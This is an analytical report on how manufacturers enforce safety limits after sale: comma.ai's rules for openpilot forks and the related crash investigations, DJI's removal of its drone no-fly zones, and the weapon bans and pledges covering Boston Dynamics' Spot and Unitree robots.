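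Chen and colleagues introduced steering faults in simulations and let a simulated driver respond. A driver who reacted in 1 second prevented 77.5% of the accidents, and one who took 2.5 seconds prevented 48.3%. The faults shifted the predicted curve of the road by 3%, so the simulations did not test a swerve at the limit.

Someone might want a higher limit for ordinary reasons. At 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour), a limit of 2.5 metres per second squared on sideways acceleration lets openpilot follow only bends with a radius of about 365 metres or more. On a tighter bend, the car would run wide unless the driver helped. Doubling the limit would halve that radius but leave the driver a third less time to catch a mistake.

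### The rules for forks

comma.ai's current rules forbid every fork to disable or weaken driver monitoring, or the checks on excessive steering, acceleration and braking commands. They do allow changes to the safety code, which the older blog post told developers to leave alone, but with conditions. A fork that changes this code loses the right to use the openpilot trademark. It must also keep comma.ai's full set of automated safety tests, pass all of them, and add tests for whatever it has changed. comma.ai bans developers who break the rules from its servers, along with their users.

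The tests are the most useful part of this policy, because anyone can run them instead of having to judge whether a fork is "safe". A fork that doubled the steering limit should fail if the tests cover that limit for that car. But the developer runs the tests, and the rules do not require anyone else to see the results. A pass also does not show which version a particular owner has installed. The tests belong to the safety code, so they presumably would not catch a change to driver monitoring, which is elsewhere in the software.

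sunnypilot has adopted the policy and turned parts of it into concrete prohibitions. sunnypilot's *Prohibited Safety Modifications* rules out any reduction in the strictness of driver monitoring. Pressing the brake must end openpilot's control of speed, and releasing the brake must not restore it automatically. A fork or device that breaks these rules loses access to both comma.ai's and sunnypilot's channels.

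In this list, sunnypilot's brake rule is narrower than comma.ai's older explanation, in which the brake pedal cancels all of openpilot's control. The rule refers only to acceleration and deceleration. Read literally, it would allow a version that kept steering after the driver braked, which seems to conflict with comma.ai's requirement that the brake pedal return manual control.

Until July 2024, outsiders could not easily check sunnypilot's compliance either, because its developers shipped its panda safety program only in compiled form, which people cannot readily read. They then published all of the program's source code, partly on the grounds that open code is easier to audit, but confirming compliance still requires someone to audit it.

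### What a server ban can enforce

comma.ai's servers store recordings of drives and let owners look at them. The company also sells subscriptions that include mobile data and cloud storage. A banned owner loses some or all of this, which is a real cost to people who use it. The ban also warns anyone choosing between forks, and gives developers who want a large following a reason to stay within the rules. sunnypilot's decision to apply the same penalty suggests that the threat carries some weight.

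According to Apilot's notes, comma.ai has put it on a list of unsafe forks, probably because of its changes to driver monitoring, and devices that upload data will be banned. A ban does not stop the car from driving itself, because the software runs on the device in the windscreen. The notes advise anyone in doubt to install the official version, but Apilot's developer kept offering Apilot for download and told users that they were responsible for any accidents.

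Detection is also limited, because comma.ai can recognise a forbidden fork only if the device connects to its servers, and any owner can turn off openpilot's data collection, for reasons that may have nothing to do with forks. Banning a device may make a crash harder to investigate, because comma.ai then has fewer records from the cars most likely to have altered safety code. The ban also leaves the altered software in place, whereas a factory inspector who finds a changed checksum can keep the robot switched off until someone corrects the setting.

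Nobody has published figures on how many forks comply with the rules, or how many cars run a fork that does not. sunnypilot's user count and Apilot's notes show that both compliant and noncompliant forks exist, but not in what proportion.

comma.ai could control the software on its devices more tightly. 汽车商业评论 describes this as one of the company's options: restrict unverified forks, and build complete testing and crash records for each car model. The price would be much of the freedom that attracted developers in the first place.

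### What the crashes show

On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 30,000 comma.ai devices and the openpilot software that runs on them. The agency listed five crashes, which killed three people and injured 11. Lambert reports that the agency had confirmed the system was on or engaged in several of the crashes, and that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to" vehicles in its lane. The investigation is preliminary, and the agency has found no defect so far.

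At least one of the fatal crashes apparently involved a fork. In February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 in Louisiana hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its emergency lights on, and two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, identifies the software as FrogPilot, a third-party version of openpilot. comma.ai told the regulator only that the device appeared to be running third-party software. This does not show that a change by FrogPilot's developers caused the crash, since a fork may keep openpilot's neural network, and comma.ai itself warns that stationary vehicles in the lane can affect its cruise control.

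Unmodified systems have the same weakness. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), covers two fatal collisions, one in Texas and one in Pennsylvania. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's factory-fitted hands-free system, struck a stationary vehicle at highway speed.

A crash in Missouri in September 2025 is more relevant to driver monitoring. A Honda Accord hit the vehicle ahead at about 82 miles per hour, causing serious injuries. According to a police report and court documents cited by Honda, the driver had set the cruise control to 80 and fallen asleep. If that is right, either the monitoring was not working or its warnings were not enough. 汽车商业评论 points out that what openpilot can do when a driver stops responding also depends on the car. If it controls the speed,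 it may be able to slow down. If it only steers, it can sound a warning or stop steering, but it is dangerous to stop steering at 80 miles per hour.

TechRadar's *Comma's self-driving car kit faces federal probe* reports that NHTSA intends to establish the state of the system in each crash. This will take some work, since two identical devices can run different software and the factory cruise control may have been handling the speed. Even complete findings on five crashes would not show whether forks are more dangerous than the official version. That comparison also requires the number of miles driven with each, and comma.ai's website gives only a combined total of more than 400 million.

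### Tests of independent safety layers

All the crashes on NHTSA's list involve a failure to respond to a vehicle ahead, a kind of failure that panda cannot correct. Chen and colleagues tested which other safety layers might correct it. They connected openpilot to a driving simulator and had it approach slower cars at 50 miles per hour. In each run, they made the car ahead seem farther away than it was, distorted the curve of the road, or did both. With no safety layers, every run ended in an accident. They then added a simulated driver with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, a software copy of panda's command check, and automatic emergency braking.

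| Layers switched on | Accidents prevented: false distance | False curve | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver and command check | 45.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| Emergency braking using openpilot's false data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |

Emergency braking with its own sensor prevented every accident in the false-distance runs, but the same braking program prevented fewer than one in five when it relied on openpilot's corrupted data. A safety layer that runs as a separate program therefore also needs its own sensor if it is to act when openpilot fails to.

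The results provide much less evidence about panda. Chen and colleagues never ran the command check by itself, and adding it to the driver had no consistent benefit. Even the small gain in the false-distance runs is doubtful, because the accident rates printed for the driver alone imply that it prevented 48% of accidents, rather than 40%. A weak effect would make sense, though, because a car that misjudges a gap may speed up gently, and a check on the size of each command would not block that.

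The study was done entirely in simulation, with a driver who followed fixed rules, and it tested deliberate interference with the official software rather than any fork. Even without interference, openpilot crashed in 10 of the 20 runs in which the car ahead suddenly braked to a stop.

Many cars that can run openpilot have factory-installed emergency braking, and a fork that changes only openpilot's code does not change the braking system's software. Whether emergency braking still works while openpilot is driving depends on the car model. Chen and colleagues note that in some cars the braking system may share the driver assistance system's data, and that other cars turn emergency braking off entirely while driver assistance is active.

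## DJI drones and the removal of no-fly zones

comma.ai publishes rules to stop outsiders from weakening openpilot's limits. The drone manufacturer DJI, by contrast, withdrew one of its own limits from machines it had already sold. DJI is a Chinese company and the largest drone manufacturer in the world. In 2013 it began fitting its drones with a geofence, which is software that keeps a vehicle out of mapped areas by comparing its position with a list of zones. No law required this. Between January 2024 and late 2025, DJI replaced the geofence's blocks with warnings that a pilot can dismiss, which left the pilot to decide whether to enter a no-fly zone.

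### How the geofence worked

Each drone had a GPS receiver and a list of sensitive places such as airports, prisons and nuclear power plants. Brendan Schulman (2017), then DJI's head of policy, said in his *Prepared Statement* to a US Senate committee that a pilot who flew near one of these places first got a warning. Closer in, the drone overrode the pilot, stopped and hovered. If someone carried it into the zone, it would not take off.

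DJI's *Airport GEO Zones* describes four kinds of zone around an airport.

| Zone | Where | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | A strip 1.2 km wide that covers the runway and 3 km beyond each end | No flight |
| Authorization | A larger oval around the runway | No flight until the user unlocked the zone with a verified account |
| Altitude | Areas that fan out from the corners of the strip | No flight above 60 m, or above 150 m farther out |
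| Enhanced warning | A further 2 km around the oval | No take-off until the user pressed "Confirm" |

The geofence had gaps from the start. DJI did not block flights around heliports or private airstrips, although its app sometimes showed a warning there. The geofence also could not block flights in places missing from the drone's list. In January 2015, after a DJI Phantom crashed on the White House grounds, the company issued an update that blocked flights in Washington and set zones around more than 10,000 airports. Fortune (2015) reported that most owners could decline the update and lose only future features. Fortune also reported that DJI added live data on temporary restrictions, such as those over a forest fire, that November.

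A pilot could also bypass the geofence by disabling GPS. DJI partly addressed this by making drones that entered a restricted zone without a GPS signal land as soon as the signal returned.

### How pilots got an unlock

Pilots could unlock an authorization zone themselves, but they had to apply to DJI to unlock a restricted zone. According to *How to unlock GEO zones on your DJI Drone*, a guide by the retailer heliguy, applicants needed the serial number of the drone's flight controller, the coordinates and altitude of the flight, and any letters of permission. If DJI approved the request, the pilot loaded a licence into the flight app. Licences lasted up to one year for individuals and three years for verified organisations.

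Accounts differ on how long authorization took. DJI (2018) announced that its authorization team now worked around the clock and handled most requests within 30 minutes, though unusual ones took longer. DroneDJ's *DJI's global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025) describes commercial operators and emergency crews waiting hours or days. Both could be true, since DJI's figure is seven years older and covers only "most" requests. Neither source includes a breakdown of waiting times.

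### From blocks to warnings

DJI began removing its no-fly zones in January 2024, in the UK and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France. It added Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg that June, and the US on 13 January 2025, according to DJI (2025). The remaining EU countries followed the same month. In the US, the company replaced its own map with data from the FAA, the federal aviation regulator, and turned the restricted zones into enhanced warning zones. The rest of the world followed from 17 November 2025, and DJI planned to close its unlock service by early 2026.

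To get the new map in 2025, a US owner had to connect the app to the internet and press "Update" on a pop-up notice. An owner who ignored the notice presumably kept the old blocks for a while. Owners had also been able to decline the 2015 update that added zones.

The FAA told Popular Science that it does not require geofencing (*New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*), so DJI was free to remove it. An airport that had relied on the geofence lost that protection without anyone tampering with a drone. Pilots still get a warning, but it prevents harm only if they heed it.

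DJI answered its critics in a blog post, arguing that the geofence had always been a tool for education, never enforcement. That does not fit the company's earlier descriptions, since in 2018 it credited the system with "helping prevent unauthorized flights in the most sensitive locations". Software that overrides the pilot and prevents take-off also does more than educate.

### The argument from delay

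DJI's better argument is that the geofence slowed down people who were allowed to fly. A geofence checks where a drone is, but not whether its pilot has permission to be there. Schulman made this point to the Senate in 2017 while defending the system. Ventura County in California used a small drone to inspect its airports at Camarillo and Oxnard, monitor wildlife and help guard the perimeter. The geofence initially blocked these flights on the airports' own property, and DJI had to devise a workaround. A live geofence could also ground the drones that firefighters were using at wildfires.

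In 2017, however, DJI was seldom the slowest part of getting permission to fly. Schulman told the same committee that commercial pilots waited weeks for the FAA to approve flights near airports, so another half hour at DJI would hardly have mattered. The FAA then introduced LAANC, an automated system that approves many of these flights immediately. DJI's process changed little, so a pilot could get FAA clearance in seconds and still have to apply to DJI, wait for an employee to review the application, and load the licence.

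DJI based its airport zones on an international template that did not always match the FAA's data, so DJI could block flights that the FAA allowed.

Delay matters most in emergencies. DroneXL (2025) quotes Wayne Baker, DJI's director of public safety integration, about a search for an autistic child missing in bad weather, in which the team had no time to go through its permissions. Suppose a child has been missing for an hour and walks at 3 kilometres per hour. The child could be anywhere within 3 kilometres of the starting point, an area of about 28 square kilometres. Even the 30-minute wait that DJI advertised in 2018 could extend that radius to 4.5 kilometres and more than double the search area, to about 64 square kilometres.

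There is little evidence that the geofence often delayed rescues. DJI has no documented case in which a delay led to a death. It points instead to a map of more than 1,000 drone-assisted rescues since 2013, but the geofence was in force for most of that period. The map shows that drones are useful in rescues, but gives little indication of how often the geofence interfered.

For businesses, the burden was more routine. Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, said that about half of US urban areas lie in controlled airspace, so a roof inspection often needed approval from the FAA and then from DJI. Probably well under half of urban flights needed both, because, according to an older DJI description, the company generally issued only warnings in controlled airspace and blocked flights only closer to an airport. The change also saved DJI the expense of reviewing applications day and night,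 though the company says this saving was not a main reason for it.

### Standing unlocks for public agencies

DJI's Qualified Entities Program already spared emergency services the wait. A police force, fire service or search and rescue team could apply in advance to have the limits lifted for a long period. According to DJI's *Qualified Entities Program (QEP)*, the company promised to remove all US geofencing and altitude limits from verified agencies' enterprise drones. The agency downloaded a certificate to the drone, which could then take off anywhere in the country where the agency had applied, according to the same source. Coptrz's *DJI announce Qualified Entities Programme for public safety organisations* reports that in Europe the unlock had no time limit but was valid only in the agency's own country.

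Records from the City of Everett, Washington, show that an agency applying to unlock its drones had to submit an application form, signed terms of use, and either the chief pilot's licence, renewed with DJI every six months, or an equivalent FAA authorization. The documents also mention training and maintenance plans, emergency procedures, and a process for handling drones at the end of their life. That process is sensible because an unlocked drone sold second-hand could let its new owner fly in no-fly zones too.

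Agencies could also request a broad unlock through the ordinary application process. Colorado's *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance* offers a template letter that asks DJI to unlock an agency's whole fleet throughout the state. Agencies that had done neither needed more than an official waiver for a temporary flight restriction. DroneSense's *DJI Unlocking* says they must also send DJI a copy of the waiver and their aircraft's serial numbers.

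The programme weakens the case for removing the geofence altogether, because a search team with a standing unlock could have launched at once while the blocks stayed in place for everyone else. But the programme covered public agencies and enterprise drones. Schulman counted at least 59 people whom drones had helped to save in the two years before his testimony, and a bystander or volunteer with a consumer drone was involved in a third of those rescues. A standing unlock for fire departments would not have helped those bystanders and volunteers, or the roof inspector.

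If DJI's software had accepted a LAANC clearance as an unlock, the inspector might have avoided the second wait, and pilots without clearance would still have been blocked. DJI did not explain in its announcement or its later blog post why it did not do this.

### What the critics say

Schulman, who had left DJI by then, became one of the most prominent critics of the change. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted areas* (2025) quotes posts in which he claims "substantial evidence" that geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety, but the quoted posts do not include that evidence. In 2017 he told the Senate he was certain that the geofence had done a lot of good, but that no one could ever know whether it had prevented an accident. He may have seen more data in the years between, but nobody outside DJI can check this.

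He was also worried about pilots who know little about airspace rules, and DJI's reply does not address that concern. Welsh argued that the geofence "was never going to stop a bad actor". That is true, but DJI says it built the geofence to prevent unintentional flights. Someone who buys a drone and launches it from a park near a runway has no plan to disable GPS, so a block would stop them when a warning might not.

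Welsh also compared drones to Cessnas, which don't prevent their pilots from entering restricted airspace. The comparison works better for commercial drone pilots, who must hold a certificate, than for hobbyists, who need to pass only a basic online safety test.

DJI's remaining argument is that regulators now have a better tool in Remote ID, a US rule that requires most drones to broadcast their identity and position, along with the location of the pilot or the take-off point. Remote ID helps police find a pilot after a drone has entered a zone, but it does not keep the drone out. It also depends on a receiver being nearby. Wallace, Rice and colleagues (2025), in *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis*, found that two thirds of the messages their receivers picked up came from within a mile. They also report that in April 2025 only about half of commercial drone registrations,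 and 31% of recreational ones, listed Remote ID equipment. Engadget notes that owners can switch off the broadcast on DJI models under 250 grams, which also lost their geofence in the update.

### The Los Angeles collision

On 9 January 2025, four days before the US change, a DJI Mini struck a Canadian "Super Scooper" firefighting plane over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. The collision damaged the wing and temporarily grounded the plane while the fires were still burning. DJI's geofence was still in force in the US at the time, and the FAA had closed the airspace over the fire with a temporary flight restriction. Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* nevertheless presents the crash as an example of the danger of drones without a geofence.

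Hunterbrook quotes a plausible explanation from DroneXL for why the geofence failed. A drone can enforce a new restriction only if it downloads it from the internet before the flight. The zones around runways rarely change and could stay in the drone's memory for months, but the zone over the fire was only days old. Neither outlet establishes whether this drone had received the restriction. Either way, the geofence was present and failed to prevent the harm. This is evidence that it was weak in new emergencies, but much weaker evidence about how well it protected airports.

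The drone may not have been broadcasting Remote ID either, and the FBI said it would have to find the pilot by other means. It did, and DroneDJ reports that the pilot was sentenced to 14 days in federal prison and 30 days of home detention, and fined $156,000. Authorities held the operator responsible, as DJI recommends, but only after the plane had been grounded.

### Flights above the altitude limits

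The FAA funds a group of universities called ASSURE to study drone traffic. Two of its projects, A50 and A83, mostly cover the periods before and after the US change. Both used receivers that pick up Remote ID broadcasts and compared the drones' altitudes with the FAA's facility maps. These maps divide the airspace around an airport into a grid and show the maximum altitude in each square at which the FAA may approve a drone flight without further safety analysis. A flight above that limit can still be legal if the pilot has a special authorization.

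For their A50 report, Wallace and colleagues placed seven sensors at five sites in Indiana and Florida and collected data from November 2023 to November 2024, while the geofence was in force. They could match flights to the grid at three airports.

| Airport | Flights in mapped area | Flights above the limit | Share of flights | Share of Remote ID messages sent from above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
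| Columbus, Indiana | 409 | 218 | 53% | 72% |
| Daytona Beach, Florida | 335 | 161 | 48% | 89% |
| Terre Haute, Indiana | 376 | 99 | 26% | 38% |
| All three | 1,120 | 478 | 43% | 62% |

A drone must send at least one message per second, so the last column roughly reflects time in the air. At every airport, it is higher than the share of flights, which suggests that flights above the limits tended to be longer.

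Many drones therefore exceeded the FAA's limits while the geofence was working as designed, because DJI had drawn its zones differently. Its inner altitude zone allowed flights up to 60 metres (197 feet), while some of the FAA's squares limit flights to 100 feet or allow none. The A50 data suggest that the geofence often did not stop these flights, contrary to DroneXL's comment that it "used to prevent exactly these kinds of incursions".

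DJI's geofence may not have kept every drone away from prisons. Wallace and colleagues tracked a drone from a fast-food restaurant in Terre Haute across the grounds of a federal prison and then over the county jail. They don't give the drone's make or say whether the pilot had unlocked the geofenced area.

ASSURE's A83 study, *Analyze Drone Traffic*, is larger. Its first period ran from November 2024 to December 2025, mostly after DJI removed its no-fly zones. DroneXL reports that the study used 166 sensors at 64 locations. According to Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations*, 39.1% of drone operations took place in mapped areas, and 58.0% of those exceeded the altitude limit for their grid square. DJI made more than 96% of the drones detected.

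This 58% and the 43% from A50 do not establish that violations rose after DJI removed the geofence, because the direction of the change depends on what A83 counted. The share rose from 43% to 58% if an "operation" is a flight, but fell from 62% to 58% if the figure is a share of Remote ID messages, as several others in the same analysis appear to be. The sites also differ. DroneXL says that A50 used the same network of 166 sensors, but the A50 report describes only seven, and results can vary a lot between places, as the three airports in the table show. A fair comparison would use the same sensors, in the same months, before and after 13 January 2025.

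Wallace and colleagues predicted that removing the no-fly zones would lead to more flights into restricted areas, reasoning that DJI drones are common and some pilots already flew over such areas. The prediction is reasonable, but they could not test it because their data collection ended before the change.

### Drone sightings near airports

The FAA also publishes reports of drones near airports, most of them from pilots. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) gives 617 reports for April to June 2025 and 601 for the same months of 2026. The headline compares the 601 with 320 reports in the first three months of 2026, but that increase is mostly seasonal because fewer people fly drones in those earlier months.

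Both spring totals come from after the US removal, so they show only that reports did not rise between the first and second springs without the geofence. A before-and-after comparison would also need the total for April to June 2024. The FAA's *Drone Sightings Near Airports* page provides that quarter's reports as a file of individual sightings, without a total.

Magill gives one older figure for a same-season comparison. The FAA received 382 reports in the last quarter of 2019, with the geofence in force, and 304 in the last quarter of 2025, without it. This drop does not show that removing the geofence made airports safer, because in those six years the FAA introduced Remote ID and the number of drones changed. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites a forecast that the commercial fleet alone would pass one million by the end of 2025. US restrictions on new foreign-made drones began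 to affect what people could buy at about the same time.

Even the 2024 figure would not settle the matter, because a reported sighting may not be a drone. In June 2026 a United Airlines crew reported a possible drone on approach to Newark, and the FAA found no evidence of an unauthorized one. Three days later a JetBlue pilot reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet, but an inspection found no damage to the plane. Public attention also affects the numbers. In late 2024, during public alarm over lights in the sky, US agencies received more than 5,000 reports in a few weeks, many probably of planes, satellites and planets. Even a pilot who sees a real drone can't tell whether the old geofence would have stopped it.

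DJI says it has seen "no evidence of increased risk" from its European update, but it gives no counts. The staggered rollout in Europe would allow a much better test than the US totals. DJI removed its geofence in Germany in January 2024, in Estonia in June, and in some other EU countries only a year after Germany. If incursions near German airports had risen in the spring of 2024 while incursions in countries that still had the geofence stayed level, the removal would be the most likely cause. DJI may have even better evidence if its apps record how often pilots dismiss a warning and take off inside a former no-fly zone.

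## Weapons on Spot and Unitree robots

DJI enforced its no-fly zones with software that could stop a drone from taking off. Boston Dynamics, an American manufacturer, forbids buyers to arm its four-legged robot Spot, but the ban is a clause in the sales contract, and the robot can carry a gun as easily as a camera. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer that sells far more robots, has signed a public pledge against arming them. Contracts and pledges work only if buyers respect them or the manufacturer can act against those who don't.

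### What Spot's buyers agree to

Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025) prohibits intentionally using Spot "to harm or intimidate any person or animal". Buyers also may not turn Spot into a weapon or use it to enable one, which covers a robot that only carries a gun that someone fires remotely.

A buyer who breaks the ban loses the warranty and the right to free repairs under it. The software licence also ends "automatically and immediately", and Boston Dynamics may disable some or all of the robot's functions. Losing the software is the heaviest sanction, because the buyer owns the hardware but only licenses the software that makes the robot walk.

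Normally neither Boston Dynamics nor the buyer can claim indirect losses from the other, but this protection does not apply when the buyer breaks the rules on use, so Boston Dynamics could try to recover the cost of damage to its reputation. The buyer must also cover claims from people injured by the misused robot.

The terms also require US police forces and other public safety agencies to publish a policy on Spot's use before their first robot arrives. The policy should address weapons as well as privacy, surveillance and civil rights. Residents and journalists can then check whether the police follow it. The terms don't require anything similar of private buyers.

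The contract binds only those who agreed to it. Someone who buys a used Spot has promised Boston Dynamics nothing, although the company could presumably refuse that person a software licence, since the first buyer is not allowed to transfer theirs. To enforce the contract, the company also has to find out about a breach. The terms allow it to use data from the robot for support and product improvement, but do not mention checking how customers use the robot.

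### The paintball gun on Spot

In February 2021, the Brooklyn art group MSCHF mounted a .68-calibre paintball gun on a Spot it had bought for $74,500. It put the robot in a mock art gallery and let strangers drive it and fire the gun from their phones. A website picked a new driver at random every two minutes. MSCHF wanted to show that police forces and armies would eventually use such robots as weapons.

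Boston Dynamics knew about the gun beforehand. Michael Perry, the company's vice president of business development, said in Digital Trends' *They strapped a paintball gun onto a Spot robot* that MSCHF had approached Boston Dynamics months earlier about a project. Perry had suggested that Spot paint pictures with its arm, and MSCHF later came back with its plan for the gun. MSCHF told Daily Dot that it revealed the plan only after the robot had arrived. It also claimed that Boston Dynamics offered it two more Spots for free if it took the gun off.

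The company's public statement, issued four days before the event, does not fit Perry's account. Inquirer Technology's *Art installation showcases robo-dog paintball rampage; Boston Dynamics condemns use of tech* (2021) quotes it as beginning "Today we learned that an art group is planning a spectacle".

If MSCHF's timing is right, Boston Dynamics' best chance to prevent the project, refusing the sale, had already passed. Perry said he had recently turned down a lucrative order from a haunted house that wanted Spot to frighten its visitors. After delivery, the company's control depended on the robot's need to contact its servers. MSCHF wrote that every Spot has a "backdoor override", but Perry denied that the company could switch a robot off instantly. He said it could revoke the licence tied to a robot's serial number, so that the robot could no longer connect to the server for its periodic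 updates and "won't be active anymore". He did not say how long this would take.

There is no sign that the company revoked the licence. It condemned the project and warned that the warranty might be void, which would mean no more updates, according to BBC's *Spot*. Perry said the company was considering its legal options but it was "unclear" whether the project broke the terms. His doubt is understandable, because the company's statement at the time summarised the terms as requiring lawful use and forbidding uses that harm or intimidate people or animals, and MSCHF's users were shooting at artworks in a closed room. The current ban on enabling "any weapon" would apply more clearly, though a lawyer might still dispute whether a paintball gun is a weapon.

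Shutting the robot down would also have helped MSCHF. Its programmer, Matt Rayfield, said that a shutdown would bring "a whole second wave of press".

The event went ahead on 24 February and, according to The Conversation, ended with Spot malfunctioning. This is not good evidence of a remote shutdown. During a preview for Daily Dot, the robot had already fallen twice on a slippery patch of floor and got up by itself both times.

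Daily Dot's reporter also tried to ram the robot into a stack of boxes. Spot brushed against objects, but its obstacle detection prevented a head-on collision, so one of the manufacturer's safety limits still worked with the gun attached. That limit was adequate for a robot whose main danger was bumping into things, but it offered no protection against paintballs.

### The 2022 pledge

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots (Axios, *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots*, 2022). They were responding to what they called "makeshift efforts" by a small number of people to arm commercial robots. Air Force Times (2022) describes a video of one such effort from that July, in which a Unitree robot fires a weapon that a Russian hoverbike manufacturer had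 reportedly fitted.

The letter contains four promises, and outsiders can check some of them much more easily than others.

| Promise | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Not to arm the signatory's own robots or software | Its products, advertising and trade-show displays |
| Not to support others who do so | Sales and service records, which are mostly private |
| To review customers' intended uses "when possible" | Very little, since the signatory decides what is possible and need not publish its reviews |
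| To explore technical features that reduce the risk | Features it announces |

The promise about customers is the weakest. It requires a review but does not specify what a signatory must do if a customer's plans look suspicious. Knowingly selling a robot to someone who planned to arm it would probably break the promise not to support others in doing so, but a signatory that asked no questions could say that a review had not been possible. The letter does not provide for an auditor, regular reports or a penalty.

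The pledge also includes an exception for "existing technologies" that states use to defend themselves and uphold their laws, to which the signatories do not object. The more natural reading is that the signatories were not criticising weapons that armies and police forces already had, and that their promises about their own robots still apply when the customer is an army. The exception could also be read more generously, as allowing an army to arm a signatory's robot.

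Open Robotics could promise even less control over its users. It maintains ROS, free software that many robots run on, under licences that allow almost any use. Open Robotics admits in *General purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022) that it is "difficult, if not impossible" to limit the use of its software in weapons. It can refuse to help build an armed robot, but that robot may still run on ROS.

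Buyers could also go to a company that had not signed the pledge. Ghost Robotics, an American competitor, had displayed a four-legged robot with a rifle on its back at a US Army trade conference in 2021. Boston Dynamics conceded that the pledge alone could not address all the risks.

### Unitree robots with Chinese troops

In May 2024, less than two years after the pledge, Chinese state television showed a four-legged robot with an automatic rifle at a joint exercise with Cambodia. A soldier in the video said such robots could replace people in reconnaissance and in striking targets (CNN, 2024). A person steered the robot remotely. AOL's *Meet the Chinese army's latest weapon* reports that it appeared to be an off-the-shelf machine with a rifle bolted on top, and that Unitree's name was clearly visible. Reuters' *How U.S. military funding propelled China's robot dogs* identifies the robot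 as a modified version of Unitree's B1.

In April 2025, the Chinese military released a video titled "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come", in which a robot with a rifle runs beside soldiers and fires at a target. Kharon, a company that researches security and sanctions risks, reports that a close-up shows the logo of the Go2, a cheaper Unitree model. In July, a vocational college in Chongqing posted pictures of two armed Unitree robots, one with a rifle and the other with a rocket launcher. According to state media, students and staff developed the demonstration with a military training team.

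Unitree says its robots are for civilian use. ThePrint (2024), citing the Financial Times, reports that the company denied supplying the Chinese military. According to ThreatBeat, Unitree said in August 2025 that third parties had made all the military modifications.

The videos are good evidence that someone armed Unitree robots, but they do not show who did it or how the army got them. Unitree's explanation is plausible because soldiers can arm a robot without its manufacturer's help. Kharon reports that US Marines did so in November 2023, when they tested a Unitree robot with a rocket launcher.

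Sales records are a better test of the pledge because they concern Unitree's own actions rather than its customers'. Kharon examined Chinese procurement records and found that at least eight universities with licences for classified defence work had bought Unitree products. One was North University of China, which is known for weapons research. In documents from December 2022, two months after the pledge, the university listed the purpose of its Unitree purchase as "weapon science and technology".

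Anyone reviewing that customer's plans should have had questions. But the university may have stated its purpose only to the procurement authorities, and it may have bought through a dealer. Weapons research also does not have to involve mounting a weapon on the robot. The purchase is a reason to doubt that Unitree reviewed its customers carefully, but it does not prove that the company knowingly supported arming its robots.

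Unitree would find it hard to review every buyer. Reuters reports that Unitree sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025, and its Go2 costs $1,600 and can be ordered online. Boston Dynamics could more easily interview each buyer, since it sold 400 Spots in the year before the MSCHF event and each costs $74,500.

Outsiders may never learn what Unitree knew about the Chinese army's use of its robots. In March 2025, China introduced rules that restrict what people may publish about its military. Austin Wang of the research organisation RAND told Kharon that Unitree could not legally disclose such details even if it had them.

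The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies has included Unitree since June 2026. Reuters reports that the Pentagon described the company as a contributor to China's defence industry. A company can qualify through its links to the Chinese state, so the listing is not a finding that Unitree armed a robot. For example, the Federal Register (2026) entry for the software company Qihoo 360 cites its affiliation with two ministries.

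The practical effect of being listed is also limited. Ynet's *Pentagon targets Alibaba, Baidu and BYD over alleged China military ties* reports that the Pentagon may no longer contract directly with listed companies and, from 2027, may not buy their products through third parties. These restrictions don't stop a Chinese university from buying a Go2 or change what a buyer can attach to one. Being listed doesn't necessarily hurt sales to US consumers either. Hindustan Times' *U.S. Expands List of Chinese Tech Companies it Says Assists Beijing's Military* notes that DJI's drones remained popular with them after the Pentagon listed the company in 2022.

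### A robot sold as a bodyguard

On 21 October 2026, Unitree released a teaser video for the H2-X "Kung Fu Legend: Guardian", a humanoid robot that it presents as a bodyguard. In the video, as described in *Unitree Unveils Fearsome Bodyguard Robot* (Landymore, 2026), the robot punches a dent in a car door, performs flying kicks and scares off a knife-wielding actor. It also pushes a child-sized dummy out of the path of a slow car, hard enough to send the dummy flying onto the pavement. The model the robot is based on is about 1.8 metres tall and weighs about 70 kilograms. The video doesn't show whether the robot was acting by itself, following a recorded routine or under remote control.

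The Guardian seems to fall outside the 2022 pledge, which concerns adding weapons to robots. It can dent a car door with its fist, so it could do harm without an added weapon. Boston Dynamics' terms are broader because they also forbid intimidation. A Spot owner who used the robot to frighten off an attacker, as the Guardian does in the video, would arguably break those terms.

Unitree asks buyers to avoid hazardous use, but it is unclear what this rules out for a robot advertised as a bodyguard. Standing between a customer and an attacker is hazardous, and so is pushing someone out of the way. A useful limit would specify how hard the robot may push or strike a person and whether it may do so without a human command. Unitree could build this limit into the robot's controls, so it would apply even if the buyer never read the request.

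### Whether the manufacturer should be able to switch a robot off

Remote disabling would strengthen these promises, because a buyer who broke the rules would lose the use of a $74,500 robot, not just its warranty. The threat might also deter people who wouldn't worry about a lawsuit.

Remote disabling works best against customers who stay connected. Server bans by comma.ai are similarly limited, since openpilot keeps running on a banned device. An army that has armed a robot has strong reason to keep it off the internet, and probably has engineers who can replace its software. Remote disabling would therefore have been far less effective against the robot in the Cambodian exercise than against the art project by MSCHF, which announced its plans, kept its robot in Brooklyn and fired only paint.

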